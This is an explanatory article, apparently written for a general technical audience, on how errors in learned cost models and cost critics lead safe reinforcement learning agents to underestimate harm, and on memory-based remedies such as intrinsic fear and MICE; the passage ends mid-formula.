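# How errors in learned cost models mislead reinforcement learning agents, and how feedback on past costs helps

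## What is a learned cost model, and how does an agent train on one?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a reward, a number that represents success at the task. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. An episode (or trajectory) is one run from start to finish, recorded as a sequence of states and actions. Training adjusts the policy to increase the reward per episode. Because the agent learns by trying things, it will sometimes try harmful ones. OpenAI introduced *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of test environments for this problem, with the example of a factory robot arm that flails at random early in training and may hit people working nearby.

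Safe reinforcement learning tries to prevent agents from causing harm. It usually gives the agent a second number besides the reward, called the cost, which represents harm or rule-breaking. A cost limit caps the policy's average total cost per episode. When nobody can write down a formula for the cost, engineers fit a learned cost model to data. This function takes a state and an action and predicts the cost of that single step. The agent trains against these predictions, so errors in them affect its behaviour. The dangerous error is underestimation, where the predicted cost is lower than the true cost.

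### The constrained problem

The standard mathematical form is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost for each step and a limit *d*. Eitan Altman set out the theory in a 1999 book, which Routledge now sells, about a single controller with several objectives, such as keeping delays and losses low while throughput stays high. In symbols, the agent should find the policy π that solves

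maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_R(π) is the expected total reward of an episode under π, and J_C(π) the expected total cost. Many papers discount later steps, multiplying each by a factor slightly below 1 for every step that has passed. At a factor of 0.99, a collision a hundred steps ahead counts for about 37% of a collision now.

The limit applies to the average cost per episode, so under a limit of 25, a policy may incur no cost in nine episodes out of ten and a cost of 250 in the tenth. Ray, Achiam and Amodei's *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced Safety Gym, lists stricter variants, including a cap on the probability of a high total, a limit on the average of the worst episodes, and a separate limit for every state. Most work on learned costs, however, uses the plain average.

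### Why cost is separate from reward

Subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the agent does harm would be simpler, but the size of the penalty is hard to choose. OpenAI gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and the trips pay well enough, reckless driving can be the best policy. In the constrained version, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

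Experiments show that the range of good penalties can be narrow. In a task with a simulated four-legged robot, *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) reports that a penalty weight of 1 led to massive costs, while a weight of 5 produced policies that never learned to earn any reward. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) reports a similar result in simulated StarCraft battles, where cost counts lost units. With eight soldiers on each side, a fixed weight of 1 gave a 97% win rate, but at a weight of 5 the agents avoided combat and never won. Since a weight of 1 worked in one task and failed in the other, it is not a safe default.

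There is still a serious case for using a single reward. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove that, under their conditions, some finite penalty always makes the optimal policy respect the safety constraints, and that larger penalties do not harm optimality. The robot that learned nothing at a weight of 5 does not contradict this, because the theorem concerns the best possible policy and the experiment concerns the policy that training actually reached. Massiani and colleagues also note that the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute. *ROSARL* (2023) tries to find the smallest penalty that minimises the chance of reaching unsafe states. It also argues that a cost function can be as hard to specify as a reward function, so the constrained approach gives the designer two difficult jobs instead of one.

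Ray and colleagues had anticipated a sharper form of the objection, that constraints merely move the problem of specifying what people want from one function to another. They answer that people can teach a cost function by the same methods as a reward function, and they conjecture that it will transfer better between tasks. For example, a rule against striking humans applies whatever the robot is building. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) provide some support for this conjecture in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, where they reused a learned cost function to train an agent with a different body from scratch, without collecting further feedback. Transfer between bodies is a weaker result than transfer between tasks, however, and reusing a cost function does not correct its errors.

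### Why cost often has to be learned, and who reports it

Some harms are easy to define with a formula. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark, computes cost from collisions, speeding, rising above a height threshold, touching the ground with forbidden limbs, and leaving the permitted area. A simulator tracks where every object is, so it can check such rules at each step.

A cost function for driving in traffic is harder to write. Chirra and colleagues point out that a complete one would have to cover aggressive lane changes, risky overtaking and every other unsafe manoeuvre, and account for all the vehicles and pedestrians nearby. Even if someone wrote it, evaluating it in a detailed simulator could take a prohibitive amount of computation. Part of the cost is also subjective. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) gives the example of uncomfortable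 manoeuvres, which passengers judge differently. One alternative is to infer the constraints from expert demonstrations, but these are expensive to collect, and a human demonstration may be of little use to a robot with a different body.

Information about cost can come from several sources and arrives at different times. Sensors and simulators can report at every step. Some costs appear only when an episode ends. For example, the StarCraft task of Shmueli and Shperberg generally adds a cost at the end of a battle if enemies are still alive. Human labellers usually work between rounds of training, because the agent may have to act faster than a person can judge. They may give a step label, which marks one step as harmful or harmless, or an episode label, which covers all or part of an episode. They may also compare two episodes. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning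 from Human Feedback* (2026) allows both comparisons and verdicts on a single episode, each a one-bit answer. Users of a finished system may complain weeks later, when the consequences have become visible, or not at all.

### The three learned parts

An agent of this kind can have three learned parts that relate to cost, and each can be wrong while the other two are right.

The cost model predicts whether a step is harmful, or how harmful it is. It learns from the reports just described. When each step has a label, the task is ordinary classification. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to classify states as safe or hazardous in a maze for a simulated four-legged robot. After a warm-up of 30,000 steps, the model identified only 20 to 30% of the hazardous states. It needed about 500,000 steps to become competent, so for much of early training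 the agent relied on a cost model that missed most hazards.

With comparisons the route is less direct. Li and colleagues add up the predicted costs of all the steps in each of two episodes. They then convert the difference between the totals into a probability that a person prefers the first episode:

P(first preferred) = σ(predicted cost of second − predicted cost of first),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training changes the step costs until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. Labels that call a whole episode safe or unsafe enter in the same way, as comparisons with an imaginary episode that lies exactly on the limit. Nobody has told the model which step did the harm; it has to spread the blame over the steps by itself.

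The cost critic estimates how much cost is still to come from a given state if the agent keeps to its present policy. A car may be doing no harm at this moment and yet be going too fast for the bend ahead. The cost model can correctly score the present step at 0, and it is the critic that should give the state a high value. In its simplest form, training pulls the critic's estimate V towards

cost of this step + γ × V(next state),

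where γ is the discount factor. The critic therefore learns partly from its own later estimates, and an error at one state can spread to the states that lead there. Its training data are sequences of steps with their costs. These may be real episodes, or episodes that a computer has simulated, and the costs in them may be measured or predicted.

The world model is a learned simulator that predicts where an action will lead. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic cycle. The agent finds a policy that looks good in the simulator, runs it in the real environment to collect new data, and retrains the simulator on everything collected so far. Each record holds a state, the action, the reward, the cost and the next state. Most of the trial and error can then take place in simulated episodes, where collisions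 do no harm. But if the world model wrongly predicts that a car will stop in time, even a perfect cost model will assign no cost for a collision, because it is applied to the predicted outcome.

Recent systems separate the parts less clearly. *SafeDreamer*, by Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), trains the cost model as one output of the world model, using a replay buffer (a store of past experience). Shmueli and Shperberg do the same for teams of agents. They note that without a cost output, the world model isn't trained to keep the details that matter for cost in its compressed summary of the situation, so a critic that uses this summary would lack them too. *Safe World Model for Joint Trajectory and Beamforming Design* (2026) applies the same arrangement to mobile base stations for wireless networks, with reward and cost critics that learn from imagined episodes. Other agents have no world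 model. Chirra and colleagues run the policy in the environment, score the recorded steps with the cost model, and update the policy from those scores.

How much each part matters depends on how far ahead the agent imagines. When Huang and colleagues train a policy in imagination, each imagined run is 15 steps long, while a test episode has 1,000 steps. Only the critic accounts for what happens after the fifteenth step. For a variant that plans while it acts, they also avoid the critic's errors by scaling the predicted cost of the imagined steps up to the length of a full episode. This assumes that the imagined steps are typical of the rest of the episode.

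### The price of cost

The agent still needs a way to weigh reward against cost. The usual method attaches a weight β to cost, known in mathematics as a Lagrange multiplier and here called the price of cost, and trains the policy to maximise

J_R(π) − β × (J_C(π) − d).

For any given price, the term with *d* is constant, so the policy maximises reward minus price times cost. The update compares each action's reward and cost with the critics' predictions. An action becomes more likely if its extra reward exceeds the current price times its extra cost.

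After one or more episodes the price itself changes:

price = max(0, price + step size × (cost − d)).

Suppose the cost limit is 25 and the step size for updating the penalty weight is 0.01. An episode with a cost of 40 raises the weight by 0.15, and one with a cost of 15 lowers it by 0.10. The weight never falls below zero, because a negative weight would reward the agent for causing harm.

This rule responds late, as Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel explain in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020), because the Lagrange multiplier, the weight on cost, is essentially a running sum of past excesses over the limit. Cost overshoots while the sum builds up, and the multiplier stays high for some time after cost has fallen below the limit. Both can oscillate throughout training. Stooke and colleagues reduce the oscillation by making the multiplier also respond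 to the current excess and to how fast cost is changing. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes oscillation near the limit as common, and reports that progress is sensitive to the relative step sizes of the policy and the multiplier.

The "cost" in the update rule can be either measured cost, which the policy incurred when it ran for real, or predicted cost, which the learned models estimate it will incur. *SafeDreamer* updates the price with measured cost in the variant that plans as it acts, and with predicted cost in the variant that trains its policy on imagined episodes. Shmueli and Shperberg update the price with measured cost, although their policy trains entirely on predicted cost.

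### A road and a short cut

In a small example with numbers from Shmueli and Shperberg, an agent makes one choice per episode, between a safe road and a short cut. The road has reward 0 and cost 0, and the short cut has reward 1 and cost 1. The cost limit is 0, so the agent should always take the road.

Even if the cost model is correct, the agent incurs the same cost many times before it changes its behavior. At price β, the road is worth 0 and the short cut is worth 1 − β, so the agent takes the road when β is above 1. If β starts at 0 and the step size is 0.1, the agent first takes the short cut and incurs a cost of 1, which raises β to 0.1. After ten such episodes, β is 1 and the two actions tie. If the agent takes the short cut again, β rises to 1.1 and the agent takes the road from then on. Measured cost then equals the limit, so β stops changing. The agent has incurred the cost ten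 or eleven times, depending on how it breaks the tie. With a step size of 0.01, it would have incurred the cost about a hundred times.

With a limit of 0.3, each short cut would raise the price by 0.07 and each trip by road would lower it by 0.03. The price would hover around 1, and the agent would keep switching between the two routes, taking the short cut in three episodes out of ten. Its average cost would then meet the limit.

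All of this depends on the cost model predicting the short cut's true cost of 1. In the version Shmueli and Shperberg analyse, it predicts 0.

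## Why do agents seek out the costs their estimates miss?

A cost model that predicts 0 for the short cut misses a cost exactly where the agent gains by ignoring it. This happens partly by chance and partly because training compares many actions and favours those with low estimated costs, some of which are underestimates. The more actions the agent compares, the more likely it is to settle on one whose cost is underestimated, even when the estimates are right on average.

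### Choosing the lowest estimate

Suppose that every available action truly costs 1, and that the estimate for each is either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal chance and independently of the others. The average estimate is 1, so the estimates have no overall bias. Now let the agent pick the action with the lowest estimate. With two actions, the lowest estimate is 1.5 only if both are too high, which happens a quarter of the time. Its expected value is

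0.25 × 1.5 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.75.

With four actions, all the estimates are too high only one time in sixteen, and the expected minimum falls to about 0.56. Every action has a true cost of 1, so the lowest estimate is, on average, little more than half the cost the agent will incur.

The same holds for any errors that average zero. If Q(a) is the true cost of action a and ε(a) the error in its estimate, then

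E[min (Q(a) + ε(a))] ≤ min Q(a),

where E is the average over the errors and each minimum runs over the actions. The reason is short. The lowest estimate can never exceed the estimate for the action that is truly cheapest, and that estimate is right on average.

Most of the theory concerns rewards, where the agent picks the highest estimate, which tends to be too high. The same theory applies to costs with the signs reversed, so the agent picks the lowest estimate, which tends to be too low. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) cites a 1993 result by Thrun and Schwartz for errors spread evenly between −ε and ε. With m equally good actions, the bias is ε(m − 1)/(m + 1) before discounting. For ε = 0.5, the bias is 0.17 with two actions, 0.30 with four and 0.41 with ten.

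The errors do not have to be independent. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that if the errors of m equally good actions add up to zero and their average square is C, the best-looking estimate is off by at least √(C/(m − 1)). The errors can also arise without noisy data. In one demonstration, van Hasselt and colleagues fitted a curve for each of ten actions to exact values at sampled states, leaving out different states for each action. The highest of the ten curves lay above the true value almost everywhere. A more flexible curve passed through every sample but was further from the true values between samples.

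The standard remedy is to choose an action with one set of estimates and read its value from a second, independent set. In the example above, the second set would give the chosen action the correct average cost of 1. Van Hasselt and colleagues applied an approximate version to DQN, a neural network that learned to play Atari games. In several games, the original network's estimates had ended far above the rewards its policy actually received, and scores fell when the overestimation began. The modified network, Double DQN, had more accurate estimates and higher scores. However, its two sets of estimates are not fully independent, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the remedy as partial.

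The strength of the effect depends on the choice the agent faces. If one action has a far lower cost than the rest, the agent will pick it despite moderate errors, so there is little bias. If the weight on cost is zero, cost estimates don't affect the choice. Once the weight is above zero, the agent favors actions whose rewards are overestimated or whose costs are underestimated. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) points out both tendencies.

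### Why cost errors matter more than reward errors

If every reward estimate is too high by the same amount, the ranking of the actions stays the same and the policy need not get worse. The same kind of error in cost estimates can still matter, because training also compares them with a fixed limit. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a small error can put the estimate on the wrong side of the limit and move the Lagrange multiplier, which sets the penalty on cost, in the wrong direction.

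Suppose the cost limit is 25 per episode, and a policy costs 30 but is predicted to cost 20. With a step size of 0.01, updating the penalty weight from measured cost raises it by 0.05. Updating it from predicted cost lowers it by 0.05, which gives the agent less reason to avoid harm. Using measured cost for this update prevents the mistake, but it does not correct the estimates the agent uses to compare actions.

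### How the error spreads through the critic

The cost critic's updates carry this bias back to earlier states. The clearest case is Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate for every action in every state. For costs, training pulls each estimate towards

cost of this step + γ × lowest estimate in the next state.

Every training target therefore contains a choice of the lowest estimate, so each step back can add to the bias.

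Suppose the earlier example runs for ten steps. Each step costs 1, and at each step the agent has four equivalent actions that lead to the same next state. The critic's estimate for each action is randomly 0.5 above or below its target. With γ = 0.99, the true discounted cost of the run is 9.6. At the last step, the lowest of the four estimates is 0.44 too low on average. At each earlier step, the shortfall is 99% of the next step's shortfall plus another 0.44. At the first step it reaches 4.2, so the critic predicts a cost of 5.4, and the run would appear to stay within a limit of 6.

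Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) derive a general formula for this build-up in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*. A critic that doesn't exactly match its targets estimates the discounted sum of future rewards minus the discounted sum of its own future errors. If a critic underestimates cost by 0.1 at every step, the errors add up to 10 over a long episode at γ = 0.99.

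The error in a target also depends on how far the state is from the end of the episode. At the last step, the target is just the real reward or cost, with no estimate in it. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2021) found that targets in a small grid world were more accurate at states closer to the end (*Regret Minimization Experience Replay in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*). Estimates for early decisions that lead to harm much later are therefore especially prone to this kind of error.

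### What researchers have proved and measured for cost critics

Many safe agents use actor-critic methods, in which a separate policy (the actor) shifts gradually towards actions that the critic rates well, rather than choosing the lowest estimate outright. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, argue that cost critics also underestimate costs in these methods. The inequality for the minimum of noisy estimates is a theorem that applies directly to Q-learning, but for actor-critic methods they adapt a proof that Fujimoto and colleagues gave for rewards by reversing the sign.

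That proof compares two small updates of the same policy. One follows the critic's estimates, and the other follows the true values, which nobody knows in practice. In the version for costs:

- By the critic's estimates, the policy that followed the critic costs no more than the other.
- By the true values, the policy that followed the true values costs no more than the other.
- If the critic is not too high on average for the policy that followed the true values, it cannot be too high on average for the policy that followed the critic. Unless all these comparisons are ties, it is too low.

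Fujimoto and colleagues assume a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, and sufficiently small updates. Their result doesn't cover a critic whose estimates start out too high. Gao and colleagues use a different algorithm, in which policies choose actions at random from a learned distribution and the cost critic learns from sampled episodes, with no minimum in the target. The reversed proof also describes an update that only lowers cost, while a safe agent usually pursues reward at the same time. The proof makes it plausible that such agents underestimate costs, but confirming this requires measurement.

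Gao and colleagues measured the gap between estimated and true costs in two methods, CPO and PID Lagrangian. CPO, from *Constrained Policy Optimization*, keeps each policy update small and within the predicted cost limit. PID Lagrangian, from Stooke and colleagues, steadies the weight placed on cost. To find the true cost, Gao and colleagues ran the current policy for 1,000 episodes and averaged the discounted totals. The critics' estimates were consistently and significantly too low across the environments. The paper plots the results as curves without a table of numbers, so it gives no typical size for the gap.

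The measurement shows that the bias exists but does not isolate its cause. Gao and colleagues mention another possible cause, which is that a critic that starts from random values is likely to be too low wherever the true cost is high. They also tried a remedy from Fujimoto and colleagues, again with the sign reversed, in which the agent trains two cost critics and uses the larger estimate. In two navigation tasks this reduced the underestimation without removing it, and they went on to propose a memory of unsafe states. The partial success fits the selection account but is weak evidence for it, because taking the larger of two estimates raises the result whatever made the estimates low.

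Two other groups found the same bias in methods that reuse experience from older policies. Wu and colleagues compared the cost estimates of SAC-Lag, a common algorithm with a penalty for cost, with average costs over 100 episodes. In both tasks they show, the critic greatly underestimated costs and the policy did poorly at staying within the cost limit.

Li, Kooij and Spaan studied five navigation tasks in which robots seldom incur a cost, with a cost limit of 10 per episode and ten runs per method. Early in training, critics underestimated cost and agents exceeded the limit. Changing how the agents explored made little difference. The researchers conclude that when costs are rare, underestimation is the main bottleneck, more than the method of exploration. Rarity may explain part of the bias, since critics have few examples from which to learn to predict a cost.

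The same experiments also show that the bias can change direction. The methods that Li, Kooij and Spaan used for comparison gave cost estimates that were either too cautious or unstable during training. Several of these methods deliberately raise their estimates because critics tend to underestimate costs, but this correction can make the estimates too high.

### Why high estimates go untested

An agent that underestimates the cost of an action tries the action and incurs the full cost. If it overestimates the cost, it avoids the action and so collects no evidence that the estimate is wrong. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) describes the same asymmetry for rewards, but in the opposite direction. Acting on the current estimates corrects reward estimates that are too high, while correcting those that are too low takes exploration,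 meaning trying actions that look worse.

Suppose two actions earn equal rewards. Action A has a true cost of 1 and an estimated cost of 0.5, while action B has a true cost of 0.6 and an estimated cost of 0.9. The agent chooses A because its estimated cost is lower. After each try, it moves its estimate for A a tenth of the way towards the cost it observed. After 16 tries the estimate has risen to 0.91, so the agent switches to B and finds that B costs less than estimated.

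If the first estimate for B had been 1.5, the agent would never have switched. Its estimate for A would have approached 1 and stayed there, and the agent would have kept choosing A at a cost of 1 per episode, even though B cost only 0.6. An overestimate can therefore cause harm too, by keeping the agent from trying a safer action. Occasional random actions would reveal the mistake, but in a dangerous environment they can also cause harm.

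The asymmetry also affects how errors spread. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) observes that, with rewards, choosing the best-looking action is more likely to pass on overestimates than underestimates. With costs, underestimates enter the targets for earlier states, and most overestimates are left out. This is why Fujimoto and colleagues prefer a critic biased towards pessimism.

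The estimate for action A was corrected because someone or something reported the cost of 1 and training changed the estimate in response. The estimate stays at 0.5 if a user never complains, if engineers have frozen the cost model, or if the report changes only the price. The agent then keeps choosing A for as long as A looks better than B. Raising the price helps only if it makes B look better than A. When the rewards are equal, it can't, because A has the lower estimated cost and so looks better at every positive price.

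### When an agent's own experience does not correct its errors

Even when every cost is reported and the critic keeps learning, repeated experience may fail to correct an estimate. Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020) studied this problem for rewards in *DisCor*. They call it corrective feedback when an agent acts on a mistaken estimate, sees the true result and adjusts. This works well in a single-step task, where the result shows the action's full value. Over many steps, the target for an early state includes the critic's estimate for a later one. If the later estimate is wrong, returning to the early state only fits the critic more closely to a wrong target.

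Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a seven-state tree that has a root, two branches and four leaves. The agent starts at the root, turns left or right at each level, and receives a reward only at a leaf. Every episode passes through the root but ends at only one leaf, so the agent gathers the most data about the root and the least about the leaves, even though the root's value depends on the leaf estimates. The critic also cannot fully tell some states apart, so an update at one state can spoil a correct estimate at another. When training starts with the leaves and works back to the root, the critic needs only a few rounds of training.

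A road that leads to several exits, one of them dangerous, has the same structure. The agent drives the road in every episode, but its cost estimate for the road cannot include the danger until its estimate for that exit does.

To rule out poor exploration as the cause, Kumar and colleagues gave the learning algorithm every possible transition in small environments and varied only how much weight each received. The error tended to grow for long periods at states the policy visited often. In a comparable one-step task, the error tended to fall with more frequent visits until learning had finished.

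They also prove that in certain environments with 2^H states, the number of updates Q-learning needs on the agent's own data grows at least in proportion to γ^(−H), where γ is the discount factor, even when the critic can represent the right answer almost perfectly. At H = 100, γ^(−H) is about 38,000 for γ = 0.9 but only 2.7 for γ = 0.99, a value common in safe reinforcement learning.

One remedy, DisCor, trains a second network to estimate how wrong each target is, and gives less weight to experience with unreliable targets. On a set of ten robot manipulation tasks learned together, its success rate was 50% higher than that of the same algorithm without the weighting. After 500,000 steps, it had made progress on seven of the tasks, compared with three without the weighting. These tests had no cost limit, so they show that the mechanism matters for reward, but not how much DisCor would reduce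 harm.

Liu and colleagues later showed that more accurate estimates do not always produce a good policy sooner. In their five-state example, the agent can leave at once for a reward of 2, or continue for a reward of 1 per step and earn 5 in total. Targets are most reliable for the moves that end the episode, so DisCor concentrates its training on leaving early. Its estimates became more accurate than those of unweighted learning, but it took longer to find the best policy. Liu and colleagues argue that the weights should also reflect how often the current policy reaches a state.

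Ostrovski and colleagues questioned how much learning from one's own estimates contributes to errors. They trained pairs of identical networks on the same data in the same order, but only one network in each pair, the active one, chose the actions. Across 57 Atari games, the passive network generally failed to learn well from data that were sufficient for its active partner. In about 12 games it strongly overestimated some values, and the error grew during training.

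They then trained the passive network on the active network's targets, so that both learned from the same numbers. The overestimation disappeared, but the passive network still performed poorly in all but the easiest games. Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that learning from one's own estimates makes the problem worse, but that its main cause is that neural networks make poor estimates for actions that are rare in their data. Unlike an active agent, a passive one does not act on these estimates and so does not discover that they are wrong.

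A cost critic trained entirely on recorded episodes learns passively. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) warns that such data can lead to underestimated costs, and that learning from estimates for later steps can compound the error into a large bias. The policy may settle on an action that the recordings barely cover and whose estimated cost is too low. Because the agent does not act during training, it gets no evidence of the true cost until the finished policy is deployed.

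## Why do agents return to costs they have already paid, and does a memory of them help?

An agent learns the costs of its mistakes by acting, but it can forget them. As its policy improves, it causes fewer disasters, so its recent experience contains fewer examples of them. A neural network that keeps training on this experience gradually stops predicting them. The policy then drifts back towards the states it had learned to avoid, and the agent incurs the same costs again. Several methods try to prevent this by storing dangerous states separately and penalising states that resemble them.

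### How a network forgets a disaster

In a task with few possible states, an agent can keep a table with a separate estimate for each state. The estimate for the edge of a cliff then changes only when the agent goes there. A neural network computes all its estimates from one shared set of weights, so each update for a safe state also slightly changes the estimates for other states. If no training example corrects the estimate for the cliff edge, it can drift a long way. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. "Catastrophic" describes how completely the network loses what it learned, so the term also applies to harmless knowledge.

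Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) described in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* how forgetting leads agents back to known disasters. They studied DQN, which learns from a replay buffer of limited size. New experience pushes out old, and eventually the buffer contains no disasters. Keeping all experience does not solve the problem, because disasters become a tiny share of the data. If an agent causes 100 disasters in its first 100,000 steps and none afterwards, their share of its experience falls from 0.1% at 100,000 steps to 0.001% at ten million.

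To show the effect, Lipton and colleagues built a simple task called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1. Each turn the player moves 0.01 left or right, plus random noise of about the same size, and receives a reward equal to the new height. Moving past either end counts as a fall and ends the episode. The best policy is to climb to a certain point and step back whenever the player is beyond it. DQN quickly learned to avoid falling, but with further training its policy collapsed into moving right from every position, which takes a player from the middle of the hill over the edge in about 50 moves. Because reward rises to the right along the whole hill, the agent can learn the danger of moving right only from its records of falls.

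Lipton and colleagues expect the same structure in practical tasks. For example, a robot barber might get more reward the closer it shaves, until the razor cuts the customer.

Costs can also return when the task changes. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) reports that cost can rise after such a change even when the states that matter for safety stay the same. One method in the paper reduced forgetting and increased reward but still violated the safety constraints, so protecting what an agent has learned about reward does not necessarily protect what it has learned about cost.

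### Why a larger penalty does not prevent forgetting

Even a penalty too large for any reward to offset can be forgotten, because the network learns about it only from records of disasters. If the replay buffer holds 10,000 steps and the agent has been safe for longer than that, the network trains on no penalties, however large the last one was. Increasing the weight on cost likewise fails once the estimated cost has faded to 0.

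Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested large penalties for disasters in Atari games. They defined a disaster in Pong as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, and in Road Runner as dying on the first level. In both games the penalty was larger than all the reward an agent could collect in an episode, so no reward could make up for a disaster. The agents learned to avoid disasters most of the time, but the disaster rate did not appear to be falling to zero.

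To find out why, Saunders and colleagues examined a Pong agent whose disastrous moves a separate program blocked and penalised. They could then count attempts. The agent might have kept trying such moves because its policy chose actions partly at random, or because it was still learning. Switching each of these off in turn gave the following numbers of attempted disasters per 100 episodes:

| How the agent chose actions | Learning on | Learning off |
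|---|---|---|
| At random, from learned probabilities | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Always the most probable action | 7.9 | 0 |

Stopping the network's learning helped, but removing the randomness while it was still learning did not. Even after the ordinary agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a disastrous action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten.

Saunders and colleagues take this as strong evidence of forgetting. The test leaves some room for other causes, because freezing the network prevents any harm that continued training could do to the policy, not only forgetting. Freezing is also a poor general remedy, because an agent that has stopped learning cannot correct its remaining errors or adapt to new conditions.

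### Intrinsic fear

Lipton and colleagues address this by training a second network, the fear model, on a memory that keeps its examples of danger. The fear model estimates the probability that a state will lead to disaster within a set number of steps, called the fear radius. It needs no description of the danger in advance, only someone or something to recognise a disaster once it has happened.

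After a disaster, the agent puts the last few states before it into a danger buffer and the episode's earlier states into a safe buffer. The fear radius sets how many states go into the danger buffer. However rare disasters have become, every update draws half of the fear model's training examples from the danger buffer, labeled 1, and half from the safe buffer, labeled 0.

The fear model's output then lowers the target towards which training pulls DQN's estimates. The new target is

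reward + highest estimated future value − λ × F(next state),

where F is the predicted danger, between 0 and 1, and λ is a fixed weight called the fear factor. For Adventure Seeker, Lipton and colleagues set λ to 40. A predicted danger of 0.5 near the edge then takes 20 off the target, when a single turn can earn at most 1. In the middle of the hill, a prediction of 0.01 takes off only 0.4. The penalty no longer depends on whether DQN's own replay buffer contains a recent fall.

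Researchers still use this design. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) keeps separate buffers of safe and unsafe steps for the same reason, and in particular so that its predictor misses fewer dangers.

The fear radius has to be long enough for the agent to act on the warning. In Cart-Pole, a cart must balance a pole without running off the screen. Lipton and colleagues first tried a short radius. In some runs the agent survived for millions of steps, while in others it had many disasters. In the bad runs, the fear model predicted danger only for the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. In the better runs, it often gave values between 0.1 and 0.5, so the agent could tell a slightly risky position from one it couldn't recover from. They settled on a radius of 20. However, a longer radius labels more harmless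 states as dangerous.

### What the theorems guarantee

Adding a penalty changes the problem the agent solves, so it might make the agent needlessly timid. Lipton and colleagues' first theorem limits how much reward the agent can lose this way. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best policy for the original task is in the danger zone with probability at most ε. Then the best policy for the task with fear earns at most λε less per step, on average, than the original best policy. If λ is 40 and ε is 0.1%, the loss is at most 0.04 per step.

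At ε = 2.5% the limit reaches 1, the whole range of the reward, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything useful. The theorem therefore suits tasks in which good behaviour stays well away from danger, but ε may be too large where the highest rewards lie right beside it, as on the hill.

The second theorem allows for mistakes in the fear model. Under this theorem, the average loss of reward from these mistakes shrinks as the number of labelled states N grows, and is larger for a higher fear factor or a more complex model. The agent can also limit the loss by planning with a smaller discount factor, but this gives less weight to later rewards. In the proof, the fear model's error is at most about 3,200 times its complexity divided by N. This bound guarantees nothing without thousands of labelled states per unit of complexity, and large networks have many such units.

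Another gap between the theorem and practice is that the labelled states come from earlier policies, while the errors that matter are at states the new policy visits. An appendix adds a term to the bound to account for this shift. Both theorems limit the reward an agent loses through fear, but not the number of disasters it causes.

### How well intrinsic fear worked

In Adventure Seeker, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs, while plain DQN kept falling from time to time. In Cart-Pole, plain DQN eventually had disasters at a constant rate, and agents with a fear model did far better.

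The results varied more across three Atari games, where Lipton and colleagues counted every lost life as a disaster and used a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5.

- In Asteroids, where the player shoots rocks and must not hit them, agents with intrinsic fear earned more reward and lost fewer lives.
- In Seaquest, where the player shoots fish and must surface for oxygen, they earned significantly more reward but lost lives at a similar rate.
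- In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, plain DQN earned no reward in a few thousand episodes, while agents with intrinsic fear improved rapidly.

Lipton and colleagues suggest that the Seaquest agent may have found a policy that trades lives for points. Intrinsic fear penalizes predicted danger at a fixed rate but sets no limit on cost, so an agent will still accept danger if the reward is high enough. Freeway is weak evidence about forgetting because the plain agent never learned to cross the road and so had no good policy to forget. The fear model probably helped in that game by giving more frequent feedback than the rare points did.

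They also tried a simpler memory, training DQN itself more often on stored disasters, but this did no better than plain DQN. They argue that the agent needs to learn about the warning zone as well as the disaster. The comparison only partly supports this, because the fear model is also a separate network with its own penalty.

### MICE, a memory that raises the estimated cost

Intrinsic fear changes the value of reward and does not use a cost limit. Gao and colleagues, who had measured how far cost critics underestimate costs, adapted the idea to agents with a cost limit in a method called MICE (memory-driven intrinsic cost estimation). MICE stores states in which the agent incurred a cost and raises the critic's cost estimates for similar states.

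First, MICE compresses each unsafe state to a shorter list of numbers by a random projection, which roughly preserves the distances between states. When the agent reaches a new state, MICE finds the ten most similar states in memory and gives each a similarity score:

K = 0.001 / (distance² + 0.001).

The score is 1 for an identical state, 0.09 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.001 at a distance of 1. The extra cost is the square root of the sum of the ten scores. If all ten stored states are identical to the new one, the extra cost is about 3.2. It falls to 0.95 if all ten are 0.1 away, and to 0.1 if they are all 1 away. MICE then rescales these values to keep training stable.

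The critic's target for a step becomes

cost of this step + β × extra cost + γ × estimated cost from the next state.

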